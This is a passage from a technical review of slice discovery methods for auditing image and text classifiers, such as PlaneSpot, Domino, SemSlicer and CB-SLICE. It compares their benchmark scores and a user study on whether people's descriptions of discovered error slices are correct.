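Recall matters because a slice can be pure but too narrow. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned men wearing glasses. A user might conclude that the model had a gender bias, and precision-at-10 would not reveal the mistake. Even so, many researchers measure only precision, and Konforti and colleagues still used precision-at-10 in 2026. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that returned slices can split or merge the true ones, so recall depends on the rule for matching them. SpotCheck lets a method combine the pieces of a split slice,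 but gives no credit for a slice that merges two failures.

### PlaneSpot

The researchers also built a simple method, PlaneSpot, to compare with existing ones. It takes the output of the audited model's final hidden layer for each image and compresses it to two numbers with scvis, a technique developed for data on gene activity in single cells. The two numbers are the image's coordinates on a flat map, where similar images should lie close together. PlaneSpot scales both coordinates to between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence multiplied by a weight *w*.

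It then fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture to the three numbers. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters. Finally, it ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster with 50 errors among 100 images scores 25, so it ranks above a cluster of ten images that are all errors, which scores 10.

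The best weight for confidence was 0.025, which makes that axis at most a fortieth as long as the other two. Including the axis still raised PlaneSpot's discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95 on the models used for tuning.

Compressing the features so heavily did not lower the discovery rate. In a test on 50 other models, the rate was 0.85 with two-dimensional maps, 0.86 with four dimensions, 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. The rate may drop in larger spaces because a Gaussian mixture has more parameters to estimate there.

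### Results on shapes and photographs

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Barlow, a 2021 method, divides up embeddings from a separate image network using a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no splits. Each method received only test images that contained a square, so every error was a missed square. Each could return up to ten slices. The researchers chose the settings on 20 models and compared the methods on 100 others.

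The tests on photographs used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. The networks had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The planted slices ranged from broad ones, such as zebras, to narrow ones, such as elephants with people. Because the task was harder, the researchers lowered the thresholds for precision and recall from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
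|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with pictures of coloured shapes, the best method missed about one error slice in eight. It missed more than half on photographs, despite the lower thresholds. The table has no false discovery rates for COCO because models trained on photographs may have natural error slices as well as planted ones.

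Planting errors in photographs was also less reliable. The researchers kept a model only if it detected objects at least 20 percentage points less often inside each planted slice than outside it, which left 65 of the 90 models. But a model could pass this check by failing on only part of a slice. If it failed only on distant zebras, for example, its detection rate could still be 20 points lower for zebras as a whole. A method that returned the distant zebras would have found the real problem, but might not cover enough of the planted slice to count as a success.

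Domino did worse than Spotlight on shapes but much better on photographs, partly because of its CLIP embedding. When the researchers replaced CLIP with the audited model's final hidden layer, Domino's discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80. CLIP's training images are probably more like COCO photographs than striped squares.

PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs is less certain than its lead on shapes. Both COCO figures have a standard error of 0.05, and Domino did better on models with a single broad slice. In a smaller test on OpenImages, another photograph collection, networks had to distinguish birds from other animals, and the planted slices were kinds of bird. PlaneSpot scored 0.61, Domino 0.57, Spotlight 0.56 and Barlow 0.39. The first three are too close to rank with confidence.

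On a smaller version of SpotCheck, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* reports a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15 for its own method, compared with 0.85 and 0.07 for PlaneSpot. The comparison may not be fair, because the paper's discovery rates for the four older methods, including the standard errors, are identical to those that Plumb and colleagues published in 2022 for the full benchmark.

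### What makes an error slice harder to find

When a model had several slices to find, all the methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Domino's benchmark plants only one slice per model, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several weaknesses.

In the photograph experiments, narrow slices made up 54% of the successfully planted slices in models with one slice, but only 40% in models with three. To separate the effect of having more slices from the effect of having broader ones, the researchers ran two tests. On 82 models with only broad slices, the methods still generally did worse when there were more slices. On 70 models with a single slice each, all the methods did worse on narrow slices than on broad ones.

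The methods other than Spotlight also had more trouble finding narrow slices among the images of shapes. Each feature added to a slice's definition roughly halves the number of images in the slice. If one of the features is the presence of a square, a slice defined by five features contains about 6% of the images with squares, and a slice defined by seven contains about 1.6%.

Every method was also less likely to find a slice defined partly by whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the audited model's own features, were less sensitive to the choice of defining features than Domino and Barlow, which use a separate network.

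Settings had a large effect on the results. Spotlight discovered 88% of the slices in the tuning models when each spotlight had to cover at least 1% or 2% of the data, but only 49% with a minimum of 0.5% and 48% with a minimum of 4%. Domino discovered 48% when γ, the weight on labels and predictions, was 5, 72% when it was 10, and 60% when it was 20. The researchers could choose the best setting because they already knew the error slices, which someone auditing a real model would not. Domino's default γ of 1 is outside the range the researchers tested.

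There may be no single best setting, even for one model. Spotlight's 1% and 2% minimums gave the same average result but very different results for slices of different specificity. Slice size may explain part of this difference, because a slice with 1.6% of the images can fill at most 78% of a spotlight that covers 2%, just below the required precision of 0.8.

### Separate failures merged into one slice

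To find out why methods missed slices, Plumb and colleagues looked at where the images from each undiscovered slice ended up. They classed an image as merged if at least 80% of its returned slice consisted of planted errors but no single error slice accounted for enough of them. They classed it as diluted if too much of the returned slice came from outside the planted errors.

| Method | Merged | Diluted | In a slice that met the precision threshold | Not returned |
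|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 57% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Barlow | 39% | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Domino | 36% | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 33% | 4% | 46% | 13% |

Suppose half of a returned slice comes from one planted failure and half from another. Every image belongs to a real error slice, but the precision is only 0.5 for each failure, so the method has discovered neither. A user who looks for one shared feature may also miss both. Such merging helps explain why models with several error slices were harder to audit, since a model with only one has no others to merge it with.

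The embedding could have caused the merging by placing the two failures together. The researchers checked this for PlaneSpot by inspecting the maps of the ten models with the most severe merging. In eight of them, a person could easily see the planted slices as separate groups, so the merging came mostly from the clustering step. The researchers drew the same conclusion about the other methods without inspecting those methods' embeddings in this way.

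A person might therefore do better by studying the map directly. Plumb and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet model that, according to earlier research, relied on human hands to recognise tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up for photographs. On the map, the model appeared to do about as well on tench in nets as on tench held by people, but worse on tench underwater. They then tested it on 40 new pictures of each kind from the web. The model recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. The numbers are small, but they suggest that "tench without people" was too broad a description of the model's weakness.

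In other real datasets, known error slices sometimes appeared on the map as tiny clusters or scattered outliers. Standard clustering would be unlikely to return these as separate slices.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues planted errors by mislabelling every training example in a slice, which is rarely why real models fail. They acknowledge that these errors may differ from natural ones, but they chose the technique because it was the most reliable of those they tried on a separate set of 50 SpotCheck configurations.

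| Treatment of the slice during training | Models that learned all the intended failures |
|---|---|
| Every label wrong | 100% |
| Each label wrong with a probability of 50% | 72% |
| Each label wrong with a probability of 30% | 10% |
| Slice left out of training | 0% |

This is a good reason to use mislabelling in a controlled experiment, but it does not show that the resulting errors are typical. The tests on photographs do not show this either, because the researchers planted those slices by mislabelling too. The last row also shows that SpotCheck cannot easily reproduce failures caused by rarity, since the networks handled combinations of shapes they had never seen.

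Mislabelling may favour methods that search a network's final hidden layer. To give the wrong answer for one combination of features, the network has to distinguish that combination from the rest, which should make the slice easier to find in that layer. The same may not be true of a rare subclass. PlaneSpot and Spotlight both search the final hidden layer, and they had the two highest discovery rates on shapes.

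Results on Domino's benchmark, where wrong labels cause only some of the errors, give this concern limited support. Yu and colleagues found that PlaneSpot was the weakest of four methods there. Its precision-at-10 on rare slices was 18.1%, compared with 52.5% for Domino. But it also did worse than Domino on noisy-label slices (29.4% compared with 51.7%), so the cause of the errors cannot fully explain the gap between the two methods.

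Researchers can also plant subgroups by altering the images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) added two artefacts to chest X-rays from CheXpert to create known subgroups on which performance differed. Its discovery method isolated every combination of the artefacts. The original X-rays also differed in other ways, such as whether they showed the chest from the front or the side, and these differences could still affect the groups.

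Plumb and colleagues believe that a method that does badly on synthetic images will generally do badly on real ones, but that doing well on synthetic images guarantees little. Spotlight's drop from 0.79 on synthetic images to 0.14 on real ones supports the second claim. The first is less certain, because Domino's low score on synthetic shapes came partly from an embedding better suited to photographs.

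Johnson and colleagues, including Plumb, later tested PlaneSpot and Domino on a COCO model without planting errors. They asked people to describe the failure each slice seemed to show, then checked the descriptions against further images. The descriptions were correct for 73% of Domino's slices and 49% of PlaneSpot's. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on SpotCheck, but the difference between the methods in this test was not statistically significant.

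## Whether people draw the right conclusion from a discovered slice

A slice discovery method returns a set of images, and somebody has to describe what they share before anyone can act on them. Johnson and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company whose engineer looks at a slice and decides that the model misses stop signs in snow. The company might then collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If the model does just as well in snow, the effort is wasted, and retraining may make the model worse on something else, as it did on UrbanCars. Earlier researchers had mostly compared slices with known errors, or looked at a few images and described what the images had in common. Few had checked whether such descriptions were true of the model.

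### The experiment

Johnson and colleagues randomly chose five of the objects that their COCO model recognised at least half the time: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors, for a total of 60 groups of photographs. Every photograph contained the object, so the model could only err by missing it.

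The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. They first looked at 40 random photographs of an object, then at the 20 highest-ranked photographs in a slice, with a red border around each one the model got wrong. For each of 12 slices, a participant described one group on which the model seemed to do badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard it had been to write. Participants did not know which method had produced the slice. Three people saw each slice, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total, which the researchers call hypotheses.

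In a pilot, some people described two groups at once, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. The researchers then asked for a single concept. When a slice merged two real failures, a common fault on SpotCheck, people could therefore describe at most one of them.

To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers looked for more photographs that fitted it, whether or not the model had got them right. They used CLIP to rank the test photographs of giraffes by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. Written rules settled doubtful cases. For this hypothesis, the photograph had to include a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The researchers applied the rules without knowing which method had led to the hypothesis or how well the model did on the photographs.

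A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 photographs that CLIP scored as typical of the object. The researchers dropped 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

### How often the hypotheses were correct

The first column of figures gives the main result. The other two come from repeating the check in different ways.

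| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Different search for matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

In the main check, only Domino was significantly better than random errors (*p* = 0.0007, against 0.38 for PlaneSpot). Domino's advantage over random errors held when Johnson and colleagues moved the 20-point threshold between 10 and 40 points, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30 points.

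The percentages vary so much between columns because CLIP does not retrieve a representative sample. Its results seem to be skewed towards clear, unobstructed views, which are easy for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The main check uses CLIP to choose both samples so that the bias affects both. The second compares a CLIP sample with all photographs of the object, which makes most gaps look smaller. The third uses photographs that fit the description better than the object's name alone. In a small trial, this search found more true matches than the ordinary search, but the model did worse on them. The share of correct hypotheses is therefore hard to determine, though the three sources rank in the same order each time.

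The choice of CLIP may also have helped Domino a little, since Domino builds its slices from CLIP's embedding.

Counting the 44 dropped hypotheses almost eliminates PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors. Each source started with 60 hypotheses, and the check dropped 16 from Domino, 19 from PlaneSpot and nine from random errors. Presumably the dropped ones described rarer things, which are what a user would hope to learn from slice discovery. The published percentages imply that 32 of Domino's 44 remaining hypotheses were correct, compared with 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 of 51 for random errors. (An appendix gives slightly different totals, which do not add up to the 136 hypotheses retained.) As a share of all 60, the confirmed hypotheses come to 53%, 33% and 30%. The third check, however, retained 160 of the 180 hypotheses, and both methods did clearly better than random errors there,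 though PlaneSpot's lead still fell short of statistical significance.

Each method also contributed only 20 slices, all from one model, and the significance tests seem to treat the hypotheses as independent even though three came from each slice. The participants were students looking at everyday objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that a student would miss, or might have stronger expectations about what the pattern should be. The study had no group that wrote hypotheses without seeing any slices, so we can't tell how many hypotheses someone could get right just by guessing that half-hidden objects are hard to detect.

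### Coherence did not predict correctness

Both discovery methods did well on coherence, the usual standard. Participants matched their description to an average of 12.9 of the 20 photographs in a Domino slice and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found the discovered slices easier to describe. But participants formed a larger share of correct hypotheses from Domino's slices, even though the two methods' slices were almost equally coherent.

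Across individual hypotheses from the two methods, Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of photographs that matched the description and the size of the model's accuracy gap (rank correlation 0.08). The number of matching photographs was also almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses.

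With about 85 hypotheses, the data can't rule out a weak association, such as a true correlation of 0.25. But a user who relies on coherence to decide which slices to believe would need a much stronger correlation than that.

The link may be so weak because a method can return only a group's failures, as in the earlier case of squares and blue circles. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. Out of 500 such photographs, the model fails on 50, and the method shows the user 20 of those, all with red borders. The user concludes that the model always fails on zebras with people. If the model is also right on 90% of zebras without people, the presence of people makes no difference to its accuracy.

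The description accurately describes the 20 photographs, but it is a mistake to treat them as a fair sample of everything it covers, since the method chose them partly because the model got them wrong. More data would not fix this, because with 5,000 photographs the method would have 500 failures to choose from instead of 50. A statistical correction for searching many slices would not fix it either, because it guards against chance patterns and these 20 errors are real.

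Johnson and colleagues offer this selection effect as a hypothesis about their own results. It did not surprise them, since discovery methods are built to return high-error groups. But it probably doesn't fully explain the results. With γ set to 10, the model's errors strongly influenced Domino's slices, yet these slices misled people less often than PlaneSpot's.

### Different people saw different failures

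All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 discovered slices. For one of these slices, all three wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". Two of the three viewers agreed on another 45% of the slices, and all three gave different descriptions for the remaining 30%.

Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as equivalent if either annotator thought so. Under this lenient rule, 48 of the 120 possible pairs matched. Both annotators accepted only 26 of them, and counting only those pairs would have left full agreement on at most eight slices (20%).

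Some of the disagreement is about where to draw a slice's boundary. The annotators' instructions treated "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different, because a child can sit next to broccoli without eating it. Two people who wrote those descriptions would have noticed much the same thing, and both could be right about the model. But the distinction matters to whoever collects the new training photos. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use such differences by treating each description as a hypothesis to test.

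### Collecting every example before judging

Several participants asked to see more than the top 20 photographs. One wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to find out how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let users do this as they go, and that search in particular for counter-evidence (examples that fit the description but contradict the supposed failure). In the zebra case, those would be the 450 photographs the model got right.

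*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, a tool for text that collects both kinds. A user who suspects that a toxicity detector wrongly flags comments about Muslims, for example, supplies the phrase "Muslim". The program turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" It can then have a strong language model answer the question for eight varied examples, which guide a smaller, cheaper model. The smaller model answers the question for every text in the dataset, and the user then computes the detector's accuracy on all the texts that got a "yes". The detector's mistakes don't affect which texts are chosen, so the selection effect cannot arise.

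A keyword search usually can't do the same job because the right words are hard to list. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list, including "walk", "near" and "neighborhood", found only 65%, even though the researchers wrote it after studying some of the answers.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices in four text collections where the true members were already known. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72% for the best fully automatic version and 76% when a person helped write the question. Some slices scored much lower, including comments about women, where the automatic version scored 42.5%.

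That was often good enough to reach the right conclusion. The toxicity detector was 93.5% accurate overall and 87.3% accurate on the comments that human annotators had marked as being about women. On SemSlicer's version of the slice, it was 89.4% accurate. Wrongly included comments had reduced the gap from 6.2 points to 4.1, but it was still statistically significant. Across all 26 slices, SemSlicer identified the seven on which a model did significantly worse than average and wrongly flagged one other. SemSlicer may also be more accurate than its scores indicate. When the researchers read 40 comments that it had apparently included by mistake, they thought that 24 did belong and that the human annotators had missed them.

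Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice took about a quarter of an hour and cost $1.70, against an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

The 26 phrases came from the datasets' own labels, so this test does not cover the harder step of getting from a discovered slice to a phrase worth checking. Yang and colleagues saw a little of that step with one researcher, who asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about power imbalance, and a second run with that phrase gave a much better slice. A description can be too vague to test properly, and the person who wrote it may realize this only after seeing which texts match.

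### User studies on images since 2025

Newer tools for images let users test their hypotheses by searching. The studies of these tools record how people work and what they think of the tool, but do not score whether the users' conclusions are right. In *HiBug2* (2025), for example, four practitioners chose between two tools for reasons such as coherence and ease of use.

Interviews with seven machine learning engineers in *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) show the need for such checks. The engineers seldom tested their ideas about why a model was failing and often went straight to changing the model or the data. Checking could be slow, and one engineer described spending an hour or two picking out face photographs by hand.

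VibE uses CLIP to search the whole dataset for a phrase, then compares the model's performance on the results with its performance on other data the user selects. Six engineers tried it. One was examining a model that takes a single photograph of a household object and generates views of it from other angles. The model did badly on a cluster of containers, and the engineer suspected that holes were the cause. A search for plant containers with holes found 22 objects, seven of them in the cluster. Without those seven, the cluster's error was no longer significantly higher than that of the whole dataset. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a smaller group also has a wider margin of error. A second engineer, working on the same model, thought the cause was the angle of the original photograph. Both could be right, but as with the students, different people found different explanations.

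Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP searches handle negation and numbers poorly, and give "not wearing hat" as an example. A search for collapsed lungs without a chest drain would have the same problem. VibE also lets users filter search results by the model's error before saving them as a group, and anyone who kept only the results with the highest error would recreate the zebra problem.

A test of *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can happen. The tool examines object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. It groups a detector's errors, then adds only the correct detections that lie very close to an error in the embedding. One of the six engineers who tried it suspected that snow made cars harder to detect. The engineer searched the errors for cars in snow and adjusted the results to include five false detections and eight missed cars.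 The tool reported that the detector had found 27% of the cars in this group, compared with about 78% of all cars.

That 27% implies that the detector found three cars and missed eight. Suppose the photographs contained 30 more snowy cars that the detector found, but the tool left them out because they did not look enough like the failures. The detector would then have found 33 of 41, or 80%, and snow would have made no difference. This search was therefore not a fair test of the engineer's conclusion that snow and poor visibility can impair the detector, though the conclusion is plausible.

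Slices can still be useful for retraining when nobody has confirmed a description. Three of the engineers chose eight slices for a person detector, and Yan and colleagues trained the detector further on similar images. Its overall detection score rose from 0.754 to 0.788 when they selected images by their resemblance to those in the slices, and almost as much, to 0.785, when they used the written descriptions. Further training on the original data lowered the score to 0.727. The descriptions gave the largest gains on several individual slices.

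## Newer methods that build slices from named concepts

Domino groups images before looking for a phrase to describe them, so it can misdescribe a group even when it has found the right images. Several newer methods first describe each image by named features, such as "lake" or "black bill", and then build slices from those features, so every slice comes with a description. CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in 2026, takes this approach furthest, because the model it audits also makes its predictions from the named features.

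### How CB-SLICE forms a slice

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. First, a concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in the image. Each probability is then rounded to "present" or "absent", and a label predictor chooses the label using only these values. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 features of the birds and four backgrounds (bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean). A user can override the encoder on one concept, for instance by changing "lake" to "no lake", and see whether the prediction changes.

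CB-SLICE first uses such changes to find the concepts that matter most to the model's mistakes. Let *ĉ* be the encoder's probability that a concept is present. Let *D*₁ and *D*₀ be how far the predicted probabilities move, measured by KL divergence, when the program forces the concept to "present" or "absent". The concept's score is

(1 − *ĉ*)*D*₀ + *ĉD*₁

Suppose the model gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a water bird. Forcing "lake" to "absent" lowers this to 30%, and forcing it to "present" changes nothing, so *D*₀ is 1.03 and *D*₁ is 0. If the encoder gave the lake a 70% probability, the score is 0.31. If it gave 99%, the score is 0.01. The score is high for concepts that affect the label and that the encoder predicts with low confidence, so CB-SLICE could miss a concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images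 of each class and keeps the top ten concepts. On Waterbirds, this filter gave clearly better slices than the full list.

The second step clusters only the misclassified images, using a Gaussian mixture on the log odds of the selected concepts. Two extra terms in the loss favor slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. Finally, CB-SLICE changes the concepts again to find which most affect an image's place in its slice, and reports those as keywords.

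The keywords can help distinguish failures that need different fixes. In MNIST-Sum, a test set of paired handwritten digits, the model has to add the two digits. In one slice, the encoder read the right-hand digit in a pair of 3s as a 2, so the model answered 5 instead of 6. In another, the encoder correctly read both digits as 1, but the model still gave the wrong sum because 90% of such pairs in training were red and these were not. Adding more varied 3s to the training data might fix the first problem, and adding more uncoloured pairs of 1s might fix the second.

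The explanation doesn't cover why the encoder gets a concept wrong, though. In one Waterbirds slice, the encoder wrongly labeled land birds as medium-sized, and the model then classified them as water birds because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The water behind the birds may have caused the encoder's error, but the concepts don't show whether it did.

### Scores that favour small slices

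Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error slices. They measured precision-at-10 and homogeneity, the share of all members of a discovered slice that belong to the true slice it best matches. Each cell below gives precision-at-10, then homogeneity, for models whose encoder they trained before the label predictor. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors.

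| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

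CB-SLICE had the best precision on every dataset except MetaShift, where GEORGE matched it. CB-SLICE also had the highest homogeneity on all four datasets. Its lead was widest on Waterbirds, but much of its advantage over Domino there is explained by the small size of its slices.

The Waterbirds validation set had 3,696 images, including 155 land birds on water and 44 water birds on land. The researchers used silhouette score to choose the number of slices for Domino, which came to four. If those slices were equal in size, each would hold 924 images. Even a slice containing all 44 water birds on land would have a homogeneity of only 0.05, and one containing all 155 land birds on water would have 0.17. CB-SLICE divided roughly 115 errors into ten slices of about 12 images each, which is small enough that precision-at-10 and homogeneity measure nearly the same thing.

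Starting from the errors also helps a great deal. Judging by the model's accuracy on each group, about 28 of the 31 land birds it got wrong were on water, and about 23 of the 84 water birds it got wrong were on land. Sorting the errors by their true label would therefore give an average homogeneity of about 0.59. CB-SLICE's 0.70 improves on that by far less than the comparison with Domino suggests. When the researchers trained both stages of the model together, the gain was larger, from about 0.53 to 0.76.

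Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that homogeneity may favour many small slices over a few large ones. They consider this desirable because a broad slice, such as blond men, may hide separate failures among young men and men with rosy cheeks. This is a fair reason not to penalise a method for splitting a slice. But homogeneity, unlike SpotCheck's recall, does not measure how much of the true slice a method recovers, so a method that put each error in its own slice would get a perfect score.

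A slice made only of errors has 0% accuracy by construction, so the user still has to check its keywords against images the model got right.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers gave HiBug2 the true concept labels but had it search all the classes together, which probably made it hard to express a slice such as "land birds on water". For CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women, they list women with heavy make-up as an error slice, but their accuracy table shows that the model did worse on women without lipstick (68.4%) than on women with it (98.3%).

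CB-SLICE also examines only concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary network has to train a second model or, as Konforti and colleagues point out, build a bottleneck on top of the existing network. A second model may fail differently. In these tests, the ordinary network was 75.0% accurate on water birds on land, while the bottleneck model in the table was 47.7% accurate.

### Attributes proposed by a language model

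CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts and labels for them. *HiBug2* (2025) gets both from a multimodal GPT model. The model compares pairs of images and proposes attributes that differ between them, in the main object, the background or the image as a whole. It also proposes attributes likely to make the task hard, such as whether something hides part of the object. It then gives every image one tag per attribute.

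A search program combines the tags, usually up to three at a time. Adding a tag never adds images to a slice, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the program can skip every longer combination that contains it. For combinations of four, this and other shortcuts made the search 510 times faster than checking every possibility. The program keeps a slice if the model's performance on it is at least 0.2 below its overall performance, but removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it.

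This usually produces far more slices than anyone could read. A bear classifier with five classes had 1,086 error slices, and a small model that locates people's joints had 11,357. Many must overlap, since each image belongs to hundreds of combinations. The lists are still useful for comparing models. The worst tenth of each model's slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, compared with 31% among three image classifiers. The researchers take this to mean that the detectors fail mainly on images that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data.

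*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses existing image captions or radiology reports. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, then retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the difference. A language model reads these passages, without seeing any images, and proposes features the classifier may rely on. LADDER checks each proposal by comparing the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the feature.

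On the CXR14 chest X-rays, LADDER found that the classifier relied on chest drains. The classifier's accuracy on pneumothorax cases was about 98% with a drain and 31% without. The 31% figure probably exaggerates the failure, because the program inferred whether a drain was present using the classifier's own features. If the classifier barely responds to an image, the program may wrongly put that image in the group without drains. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.3% for patients without drains. The language model's training data may also have included accounts of this well-known shortcut, which would make the discovery less impressive.

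### Testing a hypothesis on single objects

Tags don't easily express relationships between objects. "Bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" could all apply to a photograph in which a tree, rather than the person beside it, hides part of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, instead uses whole sentences as hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some of these from a description of the task alone. It produces others by sorting descriptions of regions in sample images into recurring attributes and turning those into sentences.

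GH-ESD then tests each hypothesis on individual objects. If a photograph contains twenty faces and the detector misses one, earlier methods count the whole photograph as an error, although the model got 19 faces right. GH-ESD instead marks one object at a time and asks a vision-language model whether it fits the sentence. If *z*_yes and *z*_no are the scores that the model gives the words "yes" and "no", the degree of match is

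*c* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

For scores of 2 and 0, *c* is 0.88. Working on single objects instead of whole images raised precision-at-10 from 0.60 to 0.80 for the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects".

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as *c* rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with *c* above 0.5, sorts them by *c*, and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of *c*. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, or two percentage points of error for every 0.1 increase in *c*. The hypothesis about very distant cars failed this test because the errors showed no consistent trend. Since the test includes correctly detected objects, it largely avoids the selection effect of showing users only a group's failures.

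Because the test uses the steepest slope, it can easily flag a slice by chance. A window may contain as few as five objects. If their values of *c* run from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and the model errs only on the best match, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The test could also reject a real slice in which every object fits the description equally well and the error rate is uniformly high. A variant based on rank correlation, which requires both a strong and a statistically significant association, did about as well on the researchers' benchmark (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77) and seems safer.

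For that benchmark, three computer vision researchers studied the mistakes of several models and defined 21 error slices for object detection and 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also needed only 102 candidate hypotheses, compared with HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged 74% of the hypotheses and 36% of the combinations to be relevant to a true slice. But the same model had written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own wording.

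The benchmark is also cleaner than real data because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. This removed the stray errors most likely to produce a false trend.

Hypotheses written from the task description alone scored 0.62, almost as high as HiBug2. Those drawn from the images scored only 0.21, though adding them to the first set raised the score to 0.73. It seems that informed guesses about what makes an object hard to detect can be quite effective, a possibility that Johnson and colleagues could not rule out in their study of human participants. But experts defined the true slices, and they probably thought of the same difficulties as the language model.

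### Failures outside the vocabulary

A method that builds slices from named concepts cannot express a failure it has no concept for. At best, it describes the failure using other concepts that happen to occur with it. Konforti and colleagues warn that CB-SLICE may perform worse when concepts are missing or mislabelled, and *GH-ESD* acknowledges that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

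The tests of CB-SLICE do not measure this limitation, because the vocabulary always included the features that defined the planted slices. The researchers added the four backgrounds to the Waterbirds list and the colour red to the MNIST-Sum list. An auditor of the original chest X-ray model would not have had this help, since nobody had thought to label drains.

In CelebA, for example, the 40 labelled attributes include blond hair, lipstick and rosy cheeks, but concepts for the age and style of the photograph are missing. Yu and colleagues still found their slice of women with a twentieth-century look by using the positions of the images in an embedding, and named it only after looking at the pictures.

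### Manifold compactness

Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, measures coherence without any words. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding, usually CLIP's. Let *q*ᵢⱼ be 1 if image *j* is one of the ten nearest to image *i*, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice *S* is

MC(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *q*ᵢⱼ, summed over all *i* and *j* in *S*

Compactness is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice, so it runs from 0 to 10. A long, curved group of images can score well if each image has close neighbours within the group, even if the two ends are far apart. The same group would look incoherent by variance, which measures spread around a centre. In CelebA, variance was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2), although blond men are the more specific group. Compactness rose whenever the researchers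 moved from a broader group to a narrower one.

MCSD gives each image a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

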